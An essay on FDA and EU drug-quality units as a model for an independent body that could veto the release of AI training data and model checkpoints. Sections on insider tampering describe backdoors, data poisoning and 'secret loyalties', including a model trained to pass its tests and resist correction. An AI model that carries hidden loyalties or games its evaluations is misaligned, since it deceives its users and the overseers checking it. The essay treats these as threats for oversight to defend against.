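# Pharmaceutical quality units as a precedent for an independent veto over AI model release

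## Quality units in drug factories and the problem in AI labs

A pharmaceutical quality unit is the part of a drug manufacturer that decides whether ingredients, packaging and finished medicines are good enough to use or sell. It is separate from the production staff, and the company may not ship a batch that the unit rejects. Companies that develop large AI models face a similar decision about whether a newly trained model is fit for release. One proposal would give that decision to a separate body inside the company that could refuse a model but could not train one. Drug manufacturers have worked under a comparable arrangement for decades, so their experience is a natural place to look for evidence on whether the idea would work.

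### Batches, tests and the quality unit

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legally binding rules on how companies make, test, record and release medicines. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes and enforces them. The FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Regulations* describes them as minimum requirements for the methods, facilities and controls used to make, process and pack a drug.

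Under GMP, a company approves or rejects each batch of a drug as a whole. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the official compilation of US federal rules, defines a batch as a specific quantity of material that is meant to have uniform character and quality and is made under a single manufacturing order in one cycle of manufacture. The company can't test every tablet, because testing destroys the tablet. FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million.

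Such a sample can miss thousands of bad tablets. Suppose that one tablet in a thousand is bad, 2,000 in all, and that the bad ones are scattered at random. A random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of containing none of them. If one in a hundred is bad, or 20,000 in all, the sample still misses all of them about 37% of the time. Sampling reliably detects faults that affect the whole batch, such as the wrong strength, but often misses those that affect only some tablets. FDA therefore requires companies to control the process as well as test the product, with calibrated equipment, trained staff and methods that give the same result each time. Somebody then has to check that the process ran as written, which means reading records as well as test results.

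The quality unit, which US regulations call the quality control unit, does this checking. The eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines it as any person or part of the organisation that the firm makes responsible for quality control duties. According to FDA's *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006), larger companies usually divide the work between two groups. Quality control staff assess materials and products and determine whether each batch is acceptable for release, while quality assurance staff approve procedures, review records and carry out audits. The eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives the unit authority to approve or reject materials, from incoming ingredients to the finished drug.

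### How the rules arose

In December 1940 the Winthrop Chemical Company of New York sold tablets of sulfathiazole, an early antibacterial drug, that contained phenobarbital, a sedative. *God, Motherhood and the Flag* (Junod, 2004), a short history by FDA's historian, reports that more than 300 people were killed or injured. An FDA timeline puts the total at nearly 300, and neither figure separates the dead from the injured. Investigators found numerous control failures in the plant and serious irregularities in the company's attempt to recall the tablets.

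Since 1938, the law had required makers of new drugs to have "adequate" methods, facilities and controls. Junod recounts that the application process for new drugs did not include questions to help manufacturers work out what "adequate" meant until after the Winthrop case. In 1962, the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 87-781*, which required drug makers to follow current good manufacturing practice. A drug made by a process that fell short of that standard now counted as adulterated, even if nobody could find anything wrong with the drug.

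FDA announced the regulations that carried out this law on 20 June 1963. The text in the Federal Register (1963), the US government's official journal, often required a second person to check the work. One competent person had to prepare and sign the master formula for each drug, and another had to check it independently. A second person also had to check critical steps such as weighing an ingredient, unless precision automatic equipment did the work and somebody checked the equipment. Staff had to compare the amount of drug each batch produced with the theoretical amount, since a gap might mean that two products had become mixed. If nobody could explain a significant gap, "key personnel" had to prevent distribution of the batch and of any associated batch that might have been affected by the mix-up. The text does not mention a quality control unit or specify which part of the company should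 carry out this duty.

Many companies struggled to comply, and FDA responded with the Intensified Drug Inspection Program. Inspectors stayed with a plant, in some cases for nearly a year, until the firm complied or clearly could not. Junod traces the programme to an argument between the FDA official Al Barnard and a colleague, who wanted every drug to go through the certification system then used for antibiotics, under which the agency itself cleared the product. Barnard thought certification did no more than any other system to make the drug supply perfect. He wanted inspectors to stay long enough to learn how a plant worked and whether it could repeat its process consistently. His view prevailed, and for most drugs the company continued to decide on each batch while the government inspected how it made those decisions. At least the internal half of the AI proposal follows the same pattern.

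FDA updated the rules in 1971 and then rewrote them after 168 respondents sent in about 2,000 pages of comments. The new version, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, appeared on 29 September 1978 and took effect the following March. It gave a quality control unit final responsibility for certain decisions in the manufacturing process. In its published replies to the comments, FDA let firms choose the unit's name and its place on the organisation chart, so long as an identifiable person or group held the responsibilities. In a very small firm, one person could be the whole unit.

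Some commenters feared that constant verification would damage morale. FDA replied that the checks apply to tasks that depend on human judgement and are therefore open to human error, such as a laboratory miscalculation that leads to the release of a bad product. This reply defends the checks as a remedy for honest mistakes. It does not address a colleague who sets out to deceive the checker, which is the problem that most worries people about AI developers.

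### How developers build a model

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software runs the model over a vast amount of general data, mostly text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Data engineers collect and filter the text, researchers choose the mix of data and the model's design, and infrastructure engineers keep the machines running.

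A pretrained model has learned a great deal but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Post-training shapes its behaviour in several later stages. The model learns from examples of good answers, from ratings that people or other models give its outputs, and from reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and software rewards success. Separate teams usually run these stages, often with outside contractors who write examples and rate answers. The datasets are far smaller than those used in pretraining, and a single example can have more influence on the model.

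Throughout both stages, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Engineers use them to recover from crashes, compare versions and start further training. Eventually the company picks one as the candidate for release. That checkpoint was produced through a long series of earlier checkpoints and datasets, and its provenance is the record of that series, including who changed what and when.

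During deployment, safety staff test the chosen checkpoint, product and operations engineers load it onto servers and add filters and monitoring, and the company opens access, often to its own employees first. Companies divide these jobs differently, and some senior researchers work on all of them. Developers also tend to continue training after launch to improve the model, replacing one version with another.

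All this makes it harder to say when a model has been released than when a batch of tablets has. Employees may use a model for months before its public launch, including to write code and prepare training data for its successor. A more cautious definition of release than the public launch is the decision to let a checkpoint be used outside the team that trained it, whether by customers or by other employees.

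### Secret loyalties and insiders

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has examined how somebody might tamper with a model during its development. Its paper *AI Integrity* distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which trains the model to advance the attacker's interests. The form of subversion that worries IAPS least is systematic political bias, because standard evaluations can find it fairly easily. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase switches on, rank higher. IAPS ranks "sophisticated secret loyalties" highest, in which the model schemes for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger. IAPS judged that the models it considered lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but thought that models might acquire them in the near future. Models are improving quickly, so this judgement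 may soon be out of date.

Other researchers define a secret loyalty more widely, as any hidden disposition deliberately trained into a model to serve a particular person or group. The loyalty may be narrow, so that the model inserts a known flaw into the code it is writing when it sees a certain password. It may also be broad, so that the model looks for chances to help its patron in every situation and chooses the means itself. The wider definition is the useful one for release decisions, since a narrow loyalty in a widely used model could do serious harm too. Secrecy is essential to both kinds. A model openly trained to recommend its maker's products is biased but has no secret loyalty, since customers can take the bias into account.

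An outsider can attempt this kind of tampering by planting text where a developer will later collect it. According to IAPS, a security researcher did this with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025. Insiders can tamper more directly. Researchers who study the threat worry most about senior executives and technical leads, and about states that manage to recruit or place such people. Senior staff can reach the training systems, use internal versions of a model that lack the usual refusals and might therefore help with the tampering, and waive a security rule or have someone else waive it. A colleague may well question a junior engineer who asks for an unexplained dataset to go into a training run, but see the same request from the head of research as a priority. If AI systems take over more of the research, senior posts will probably be among the last to go, and fewer ordinary employees will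 be left to notice anything odd.

This argument is about opportunity and doesn't show that anyone has tried. An attacker would also face practical obstacles. Training often has unintended effects, so a model meant to favour one person secretly might behave strangely enough to reveal the loyalty. Later training may also erode it, which gives an attacker a reason to act late or to make the model resist correction. Few people could do all this alone. They would need help from colleagues or an AI research assistant, and instructions to either can leave a trace.

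### The proposed release body

Under the proposal, each AI developer would set up a release body separate from the teams that train its models. If the body rejected a dataset, no team could train on it. If it rejected a checkpoint, nobody outside the team that trained it could use it. Datasets and checkpoints would stay in quarantine until the body approved them. The body could not train models, choose or edit training data, or change weights. A team whose submission was rejected could fix the problem and submit a new version.

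Drug regulation has a rough parallel to this last restriction. FDA's 2006 guidance advises that the quality unit should not take on the work of manufacturing staff, engineers or development scientists, and that manufacturing staff should keep daily responsibility for building quality into the product. AI developers also have a security reason for the restriction. Somebody might corrupt a model through any group that can alter it, and a release body with a veto but no editing rights does not add another such group. This protection is only partial, because a corrupt release body could still approve a checkpoint that someone else had altered, or reject candidates until only the version it preferred was left.

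A release body would add the power to act on evidence before anyone relies on a model, but it would bring no new method of detection. IAPS lists four lines of defence, all of which it regards as badly underdeveloped: securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the model, and monitoring it in use on the assumption that the earlier checks may have failed. The body would depend on the first three for its evidence. IAPS's policy recommendations to the US government cover test attacks, technical standards, information sharing and research funding, but none of them creates a veto of this kind. Some developers already have internal pre-release reviews with varying powers.

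The proposal has two purposes, and drug manufacturing bears on them differently. The everyday purpose is to stop a flawed model from being released under commercial pressure. For example, testers might find that a model gives dangerous medical advice in a small share of conversations, just after a competitor has launched and when the chief executive wants to ship on Thursday. The company has recorded the evidence honestly and people there have read it, but nobody whose job is independent of the launch date has the authority to stop the release. A drug factory's quality unit faces much the same situation when a test fails and the production manager is pressing for release.

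Deliberate tampering is a harder case. Whoever instilled a secret loyalty wants the model to pass its tests and may have trained it to do so. The records may be false, and the culprit may outrank everyone on the release body or have appointed them. Authority to refuse a release doesn't help until somebody finds a reason to refuse, and by FDA's account, the checks in the drug rules are aimed at error. Those checks could still hinder a tamperer. The culprit would have to recruit an accomplice or deceive a colleague if a second person must check each critical step, and would have to forge records if complete ones are required. These checks catch weighing mistakes, but how much they would slow down a determined head of research is much less certain.

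In practice, a release body might not know whether a fault was an accident or the result of tampering. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. A release body that had seen it beforehand could have rejected the checkpoint without settling whether anyone meant it, which is an advantage of a veto over an accusation. The follow-up would still depend on the cause. The training team can correct an accidental fault and resubmit, but if someone tampered with the model, the team's corrections are also suspect, as is every other checkpoint that shares the same data or was handled by the same people, much as the 1963 rules held back associated batches along with the one that failed.

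## What a quality unit can approve or reject, and what makes its decisions binding

Section 211.22 of the US federal drug regulations, which creates the quality unit, has only four clauses. The rest of the manufacturing rules support the unit by requiring companies to hold materials until it has decided, keep the records it reads and investigate the faults it finds. Its decisions have force because laws outside the regulations, on adulterated drugs and the people who sell them, make it dangerous for a company and its executives to ship a rejected batch.

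### The four clauses of section 211.22

In the eCFR's text, the first clause gives the unit authority to approve or reject seven kinds of material: components (a drug's ingredients), containers, closures such as stoppers, in-process materials, packaging, labelling and finished drugs. It also lets the unit review production records to check for errors and make sure that any were fully investigated. The clause covers drugs that another company makes under contract, so a firm can't avoid its own quality unit by outsourcing the work.

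The second clause requires the company to make adequate laboratories available to the unit, though the unit doesn't have to own them. Without access to laboratories, the unit would have to rely on the production staff to tell it what was in a vial.

Under the third clause, the unit approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. This clause may be the most important of the four, because a production manager whose batches kept failing a test could otherwise rewrite the test. Under the full set of rules, in the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), the appropriate department drafts a procedure or specification, and the quality unit reviews and approves it, along with any later change. According to FDA's 2006 guidance, a manufacturer also needs regulatory approval in advance for certain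 major changes, such as those that alter a drug's specifications.

The last clause requires the company to put the unit's duties and procedures in writing and to follow them. An inspector can then compare what the unit did with what it was supposed to do. A quality unit that skips its own procedure has broken the regulations even if the batch is fine.

The quality unit must reject any ingredient or finished drug that fails its specifications, even if the unit's staff are sure the failure is harmless. It may also reject material that passed every test. Because the company sets the specifications in advance, nobody has to argue about where the limit should be while a customer is waiting. People can still argue that a failing result was a laboratory mistake, but the regulations limit this by requiring the laboratory to keep complete data from every test, including those that went badly.

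### One batch of an injectable drug

Suppose a company is making 40,000 vials of a sterile injectable painkiller. When the ingredients arrive, warehouse staff check each container for damage, broken seals, contamination and incorrect labelling. They give each lot in the shipment its own code and put it in quarantine. Every lot must be identified as quarantined, approved or rejected.

The number of samples staff then take depends on how much the material tends to vary and on the supplier's past record. The company must run at least one test of its own to confirm the identity of each ingredient. It may accept the supplier's report on purity, strength and quality if it checks from time to time that the supplier's results are reliable. The quality unit decides whether to release the lot for use. If an approved lot is then stored for a long time or gets too hot, the unit may have to decide again.

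Production staff weigh out the released ingredients. A second person checks that each container has the right weight and label and that the quality unit released its contents. This last check enforces the unit's decision on the factory floor, where quarantined powder may look exactly like approved powder. One person then adds each ingredient to the batch, and another verifies the addition.

The staff dissolve the ingredients and test the solution as they go, for example for clarity, acidity and bioburden (the number of microbes present before sterilisation). The quality unit approves or rejects this in-process material, typically at the start or end of a significant phase. Rejected material goes into a separate quarantine to keep it out of production.

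Next, the solution passes through a filter fine enough to remove bacteria, and a machine fills it into sterile vials in a clean room. The company must have validated this process beforehand by showing with data that it reliably produces sterile vials. FDA's *Dosage Form Drug Manufacturers cGMPs* (1993), a guide for the agency's inspectors, directs them to look at how workers gown, how the company filters the air and whether it samples air and surfaces for microbes. Inspectors also check whether anyone at the company reviews those samples as part of the decision to release the vials.

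Now suppose that the filling machine jams halfway through. Two technicians open its guard to clear it, and an air sample from the repair later grows more microbes than the limit allows. The company has to record and justify this deviation. It must also investigate thoroughly if there is an unexplained discrepancy, or if the batch or an ingredient fails a specification. The investigation has to cover any other batches and drugs that may be associated with the fault, such as a different medicine that the same machine filled that afternoon.

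Production staff will probably do much of the investigating, since they know the machine, but FDA's 2006 guidance lists investigating unexplained discrepancies among the quality unit's responsibilities. Section 211.22 gives the unit authority to check that the investigation is complete, so a production manager can't close it by writing "operator error" on a form if the unit doesn't believe that explanation.

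The filled vials wait in quarantine while the laboratory tests a sample. For every batch, it must confirm the identity and strength of each active ingredient. For an injectable, it also tests for sterility and for pyrogens, microbial residues that can cause fever even when no living microbes remain. A second person reviews the original records behind each result. The regulations allow one exception to testing before release. Some radioactive drugs decay too quickly to wait for a sterility result, so a company may release them first but must finish the test as soon as possible.

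The unit then reads the batch record, which contains the dates, the equipment, the lots and weights of each ingredient, the test results, copies of the labels, the actual yield, any investigation, and who performed and checked each significant step. The unit must review and approve the production and control records before the batch can leave. If the investigators traced the microbes to a technician's torn glove, and the company discarded every vial that stood open during the repair, the unit can release the remaining vials provided they pass their tests and nothing is left unexplained. If the investigators couldn't establish how far the contamination reached, the unit can reject the whole batch even though every sampled vial was sterile.

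The regulations contain no procedure for a production manager or chief executive to appeal the unit's decision. Management may still try to replace the people who make these decisions, which bears on the unit's independence.

A rejected batch can sometimes be reprocessed. Suppose the solution had failed its clarity test before filling, and production staff wanted to filter it again. Section 211.115 requires a written procedure for this, which the quality unit must review and approve before the work starts. The reprocessed solution must then meet the specifications like any other. Without this rule, production staff could rework a rejected batch repeatedly until a sample happened to pass. An AI developer would face the same weakness if its release body saw only finished checkpoints, since a team could train a rejected model on the test it had failed.

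The unit's responsibility continues after release. The company keeps reserve samples of each batch, usually until a year after the batch expires, and records where every lot went in case of a recall. If a hospital complains that a vial was cloudy, the quality unit reviews the complaint, and the company must decide whether to investigate. If it decides not to, it must record the reason and the name of the person responsible for the decision.

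### Why the unit reads records as well as test results

A sterility test uses up the vial, so sampling has the same weakness here as it does with tablets. If a fraction *p* of the vials is contaminated and the laboratory tests *n* of them, picked at random, then:

chance of finding no contaminated vial = (1 − *p*)^*n*

The regulations leave *n* to the company's written sampling plan, which the quality unit must approve. Suppose the plan calls for 20 of the 40,000 vials.

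| Share of vials contaminated | Number contaminated | Chance that 20 tests find none | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 98% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 400 | 82% | about 300 |
| 10% | 4,000 | 12% | about 30 |

The laboratory would almost certainly pass the batch if 40 of its vials were contaminated. To have a good chance of catching the problem by testing alone, the company would have to destroy about 3,000 vials, or 7.5% of the batch. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the test never misses contamination in a vial the laboratory examines.

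Without the record, the unit would not know that the filling machine had jammed, which is a reason to doubt the batch whatever the results from the 20 vials. The laboratory can also use the record to decide which vials to test. Suppose that all 40 contaminated vials were among the 400 that the machine filled just after the repair. A tenth of those 400 are contaminated, so testing 20 of them would catch the problem about 88% of the time, instead of 2%.

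This works only if the records are true. Several rules make false records harder to write or easier to spot. Staff must document each production step when they perform it. Only authorised people may change the master records on a computer, and the company must keep backup data secure from alteration. The company must also compare the number of labels issued with the number used and returned, and the amount of drug produced with the amount expected.

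FDA's 1993 guide tells inspectors to watch for test results recorded before the test was done. It also suggests weighing a lot of an ingredient and comparing the result with the inventory record, so a forger has to make the paperwork match the actual stock. This is a real obstacle for a clerk who wants to hide one bad weighing, but less of one for somebody senior enough to control both the stock and the records.

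One rule directly addresses deliberate tampering by requiring most over-the-counter medicines to have packaging that visibly shows if somebody has opened it. But the rule applies to products that the public can reach while they are on sale, and it protects them from strangers in the shop. An employee who adulterated the drug before the company sealed the package would leave the seal intact.

### What stands behind a rejection

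Suppose the unit rejects the painkiller and the chief executive ships it anyway. Under the adulteration rule, printed in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a breach of GMP is enough to make the drug adulterated, so the government doesn't have to find a contaminated vial, which could take thousands of tests. It can instead show that the company released the batch without the quality unit's approval.

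Another section of govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* prohibits anyone from sending an adulterated drug into interstate commerce or causing it to be sent. The ban on causing shipment can apply to a chief executive who doesn't personally ship the drug. The quality unit's approval gives no protection, because a drug made in violation of the manufacturing rules is adulterated whether or not the unit released it.

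FDA looks for such breaches through inspections. Under the adulteration rule, a company's drugs become adulterated if it delays, denies or limits an inspection. Refusing access to records that inspectors are legally entitled to see is a separate offence. The 1993 guide directs inspectors to the annual review that a company must carry out for each drug, which should summarise all the lots that failed testing. Inspectors will be able to see there if a manufacturer often rejects batches, and they should also be able to see if it records failures and ships regardless. They list the breaches they find on Form 483. The regulations require the company to notify its responsible officials of these findings in writing, unless they already know, so it will be hard for an executive to claim later that they didn't know.

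Ignorance of a violation is a weak defence for an executive. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a large supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 after FDA inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse where the company kept food. Park had left sanitation to subordinates. The Court held that the government didn't have to prove that he knew of or intended the violation. He was guilty if his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct it and he failed to do so, though he could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to act.

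The case concerned food, but the same prohibitions cover drugs, and the maximum penalties are heavier than the fine Park received. A first offence without intent can bring up to a year in prison, and intent to defraud or mislead raises the maximum to three years. Since 2012, a person who knowingly and intentionally adulterates a drug in a way likely to cause serious harm or death has faced up to 20 years. This penalty applies only when something is wrong with the drug itself, such as a foreign substance mixed into it. A breach of GMP alone is not enough, so an executive who ships a doubtful batch can face a much lower maximum sentence than an employee who poisons one.

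Prosecutions are fairly rare. *Prohibited acts*, a tally by TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, shows 32 prosecutions and 44 convictions under this section partway through the 2026 fiscal year. Those figures also cover food, medical devices and cosmetics, so probably far fewer concern drug manufacturing. A chief executive who considered only the chance of prison might well take the risk.

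The government can also reduce the company's income by blocking its imports. FDA may refuse entry to a foreign drug that appears to be adulterated, without proving a violation. If it places a factory on an import alert, border staff can detain the factory's shipments without examining them. This is in effect an import ban that lasts until the company persuades FDA that it has fixed the problem.

The government can ask a judge for an injunction against a company within reach of the US courts. Companies often settle through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides have accepted. A decree may require the company to hire outside experts and to stop production at a plant until FDA is satisfied. If the company breaks the terms, the judge can punish it for contempt of court. A company that overrules its quality unit to save one batch may therefore lose the sales of a whole factory.

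Whistleblower rewards give employees a reason to report what inspectors miss. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and generally receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Public health programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid pay for many medicines, so a quality manager who knows their company sold these programmes defective ones may have a valuable claim.

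A breach of GMP does not guarantee a whistleblower a reward, though. In a 2014 case against the pharmacy company Omnicare, a federal appeals court held that a request for payment for an FDA-approved drug was not false merely because the drug was adulterated. A whistleblower may therefore need evidence of deception as well as proof of the breach.

All these sanctions take effect after a batch has shipped, and they deter best when a company would lose more from being caught than it gains from shipping, as in the ordinary commercial case. They deter secret tampering less, because the culprit hopes the quality unit will approve the product, leaving no rejection to enforce. Whistleblower rewards are a partial exception, since they may tempt an accomplice to talk.

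### The Qualified Person in the European Union

EU law gives the final decision to a named individual. The European Commission's *Certification by a Qualified Person and Batch Release* (2015), Annex 16 of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines, has applied since April 2016. It requires a Qualified Person in the EU to certify each batch before the company can sell it there or export it, so the Qualified Person can block a batch simply by declining to sign. The certificate includes the person's name, signature and a first-person statement that all the manufacturing stages fully complied with GMP. For a medicine sold in the EU, the statement also covers compliance with its marketing authorisation, the licence that sets out how the company may make it.

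The Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things: that the company's manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra requirements of national law, and that a register records the certification. The European Commission lists 21 further points that the Qualified Person must ensure but may delegate. They include documentation of the entire supply chain, audits of the sites involved, complete records, test results that meet the specification, and investigations that have gone far enough to support certification. In the annex, the Commission accepts that one person has to rely on the company's quality system for most of this, but says the Qualified Person should have continuing assurance that the reliance is justified.

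If several EU sites handle a batch, each must have its own Qualified Person. The one who certifies the finished product may take full responsibility or share it with the others under a written agreement. The agreement must also specify who assesses the effect of any deviation.

The treatment of deviations resembles the American one. If a filling machine jams, for example, the Qualified Person may still certify the batch only if the product meets its registered specifications and any effect on quality, safety or efficacy has been assessed as negligible. The company should also investigate thoroughly and correct the root cause. Until certification, the batch must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site. Physical separation, labels or validated computer systems must keep it out of saleable stock.

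The Qualified Person must also ensure that each batch of imported medicine undergoes a full analysis inside the EU, unless the EU has a mutual recognition or similar agreement with the exporting country. The company may take the samples at the foreign factory, but it must show that they represent what arrives, and it must also test samples taken after importation at random intervals. A factory that sent good samples with a bad shipment would therefore run some risk of discovery. This is one of the few places in either system where the person deciding on release has evidence from outside the organisation that made the product.

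The requirement to certify before sale may loosen slightly for medicinal gases. In its *Concept paper on revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice*, PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, raises the question of whether these gases need special arrangements, such as remote or retrospective certification.

One advantage of a personal signature is that a Qualified Person who signs without reading the investigation report has nobody to share the blame with. In a committee, each member can assume that somebody else read it. The American system spreads responsibility more widely, though its batch records also identify who performed and checked each significant step. The advantage of a single signatory is less clear against deliberate tampering, because an attacker has only one person to bribe, threaten or deceive, and that person depends on records and audits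 that other people prepared.

The Qualified Person's legal exposure varies by country, and any criminal penalty depends on national law. The EU's medicines directive, Directive 2001/83/EC, requires member states to enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and lets them suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting those duties. Even after the Qualified Person signs, the company holding the marketing authorisation keeps ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime. In the United States, executives who had the authority to prevent a violation can be held liable under the rule in *Park*, even if they never saw the batch record. The EU's certification duty falls on the person who signed, who may have much less power inside the company than the executives who wanted the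 batch shipped.

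## What independence from production means

The word "independent" does not appear in the eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, although people often describe the quality unit that way. The section gives the unit its authority but does not specify whom its staff report to, who sets their pay or what other work they may do.

Before FDA issued the 1978 rules, one commenter objected that a company could place the quality unit under any other department, including production, which would be a conflict of interest. FDA replied that the rules did not subordinate the unit to anyone and did not dictate how a firm organised itself. This doesn't fully answer the commenter, who was objecting to what the rules allowed. Section 211.22 does not stop a company from having its head of quality report to its head of production, as long as the quality unit still makes the decisions the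 rules assign to it.

The guideline Q7 calls for quality units "independent from production". It covers the making of active ingredients, the substances that give medicines their effect, and comes from ICH, an international body that writes common technical guidelines for drug regulators in the European Union, Japan, North America and elsewhere. ICH (2015) later explained that the phrase is meant to prevent conflicts of interest and keep decisions about quality unbiased. Whoever makes the final decision, such as whether to release a batch, should have no responsibility for production.

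The same answer appears in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q7 on good manufacturing practice for active pharmaceutical ingredients* (2015) and in FDA's *Q7 Good Manufacturing Practice Guidance for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* (2018). FDA's version includes the agency's standard note that "should" marks a recommendation. In the United States, then, the binding rule for finished drugs does not use the word "independent", and the document that explains the word is nonbinding guidance on active ingredients.

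ICH's standard for independence has a broad purpose but a narrow test, which a release manager passes by having no production duties. That manager might still report to the head of production, earn a bonus for output, and see only the evidence that production staff choose to send. Any of these could bias the manager's decisions.

### Five kinds of independence

Independence can mean that the quality unit has separate duties, a separate reporting line, protected pay and tenure, its own evidence, or an outside party it can appeal to. A company can provide any one of these without the others.

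Separating duties means that nobody decides on a batch they helped make. In its 2006 guidance, FDA wrote that it normally expects the development, manufacturing and quality units to remain independent of one another. FDA's *Current good manufacturing practice certification postmarketing safety reporting and labeling* (2024) later gave medical gases such as oxygen their own regulations, which include a binding rule on this independence. The eCFR's *§ 213.22 Responsibilities of quality unit* lets quality staff do other jobs if the company has written controls to keep the two kinds of work separate. The other job must not interfere with their quality duties or subordinate those duties to another unit. This rule is close to what the commenter wanted in 1978, but it covers only medical gases and only the effects of a second job.

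With a separate reporting line, the head of quality doesn't depend on the head of production for promotion, staff or budget. The US rules let each company decide whether to have one. In its 2006 guidance, FDA described quality departments as normally having equal standing with other departments, and noted that a senior manager usually runs the quality system. A separate line removes one superior who might pressure the unit, but quality and production both still ultimately report to the chief executive.

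Protected pay and tenure would prevent production managers from cutting a quality manager's bonus or having that manager dismissed after an unwelcome rejection. Neither section 211.22 nor ICH's answers on Q7 cover these protections.

A quality unit has its own evidence if it can check a batch without relying on what production staff tell it. The US rules are the most demanding on this point because they require laboratory access and record review. But the unit doesn't have to gather the evidence itself. FDA's draft rules defined the unit as the people who "perform" quality control duties. After companies objected, FDA changed this to the people who are "responsible for" them, to make clear that staff in other departments could do the work.

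ICH's guideline on active ingredients, Q7, is similarly flexible. It doesn't prescribe who takes the samples or runs the tests, as long as the quality unit approves the sampling plan and oversees the results. Other departments may even release raw materials and intermediates (partly made ingredients) under a system that the unit sets up and oversees, unless the intermediates are for use outside the manufacturer's control.

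This arrangement is reasonable if the main worry is error, since a trained production worker can probably draw a sample as well as an analyst can. It is much weaker against deliberate tampering, because a culprit who chooses the samples can send the laboratory only vials that haven't been tampered with. The quality unit would then receive accurate results for those vials and miss the tampering in the rest.

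An outside appeal would let the unit take a dispute to someone the company doesn't control before the batch ships. A quality manager can report a problem to FDA, but section 211.22 contains no procedure for the agency to settle a dispute about a particular batch. In 2006, FDA suggested that a periodic review by a qualified outsider "may also be useful". Such a review would assess whether the quality system works in general, and might happen months after the disputed batch had reached patients.

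| Kind of independence | US rules for finished drugs | FDA's 2006 guidance | ICH's answers on Q7, also adopted in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate duties | Not stated in section 211.22 | Normally expected, with a narrow exception | Recommended for whoever makes the final decision |
| Separate reporting line | Left to the company | Equal standing described as normal | Left open |
| Protected pay and tenure | Left open | Left open | Left open |
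| Own evidence | Laboratory access and record review required | Follows the rules | Oversight expected, but others may sample and test |
| Outside appeal | None | Outside review of the system suggested | None |

In the EU, a Qualified Person must sign off each batch of finished medicine before it is sold. In 1978, a commenter suggested something similar to FDA, with named individuals certifying that specifications and controls were adequate. FDA declined, saying that the quality unit already had these responsibilities and that management should decide how to divide them among individuals. The EU's annex on certification makes it much clearer who decides, and its requirement to retest many imported batches provides some evidence from outside the factory. The annex doesn't specify whom the Qualified Person reports to or how the company pays them.

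### Four hard cases

A three-person company that makes a single skin cream might have only one qualified chemist. FDA's 1978 replies had already allowed one person to be the whole quality unit, but someone else could still run production. The final version of the 2006 guidance went further and accepted that one person can perform both production and quality functions in very limited circumstances. In *Manufacturing Quality-Systems Guidance Spurs Improvement* (Bush, 2006), Joe Famulare, then acting deputy director of FDA's office of compliance, said the wording reflected the reality of some very small organisations, though FDA clearly encouraged them to use more than one person.

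The chemist remains accountable for all the controls. FDA also recommends that another qualified person who takes no part in production periodically review the quality work. This reviewer can be a colleague and doesn't have to see each batch before it ships. If the chemist misreads a scale when weighing an ingredient and misses the mistake when checking the record, the reviewer may find it only after the company has sold the cream. A dishonest chemist could ship a bad batch without an accomplice. The arrangement would also fail ICH's test if the company made active ingredients, because the person releasing the batch would have production duties.

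Suppose a factory plans to make 100 batches in a year and pays its head of quality a $30,000 bonus if it ships at least 95. The head of quality can reject five batches and still get the bonus, but loses it with the sixth. If five have already been rejected by December, even an honest person might hesitate over a doubtful batch that they would have readily rejected in February.

A quality manager who receives a bonus for approving batches could have no production duties, report directly to the chief executive and run an excellent laboratory. They would pass ICH's test despite having the kind of conflict that ICH wanted to prevent. Section 211.22 doesn't prohibit the bonus either. Paying for each rejection would create the opposite bias, so a fixed salary is probably the simplest remedy. Company shares are harder to avoid. They give quality staff a stake in total sales, although a single batch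 will usually have little effect on the share price. A single AI model may matter far more to its developer's value.

**The Qualified Person works on contract.** Suppose a small European company has no Qualified Person on staff and hires one from outside for a few days a month. The contractor has no production duties and reports to no one in the factory. A contractor with many clients can afford to lose this one, and may find it easier to refuse a batch than an employee who depends on a single salary.

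Hiring a contractor to do the quality unit's work improves the separation of duties and reporting lines, but it can weaken tenure and access to evidence. The company can decline to renew the contract, which is easier than firing an employee. The contractor also knows less about the factory and might not notice that a technician has left or that a machine has started making an odd noise.

ICH's position on active ingredients is that a company may use outside consultants for advice and delegated tasks, but can't delegate its ultimate responsibility for quality. FDA similarly said in 1978 that a manufacturer may use an outside laboratory, but must make sure that the laboratory is qualified and does the work satisfactorily.

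**A client approves batches that a contractor made.** Many drug companies pay another firm to make their products. Some commenters wanted FDA to let the contractor release these drugs itself if a certificate of analysis (a report of test results) showed that they met specifications. FDA still required approval by the client's quality unit, because the client owns the drug and the contractor only performs a service.

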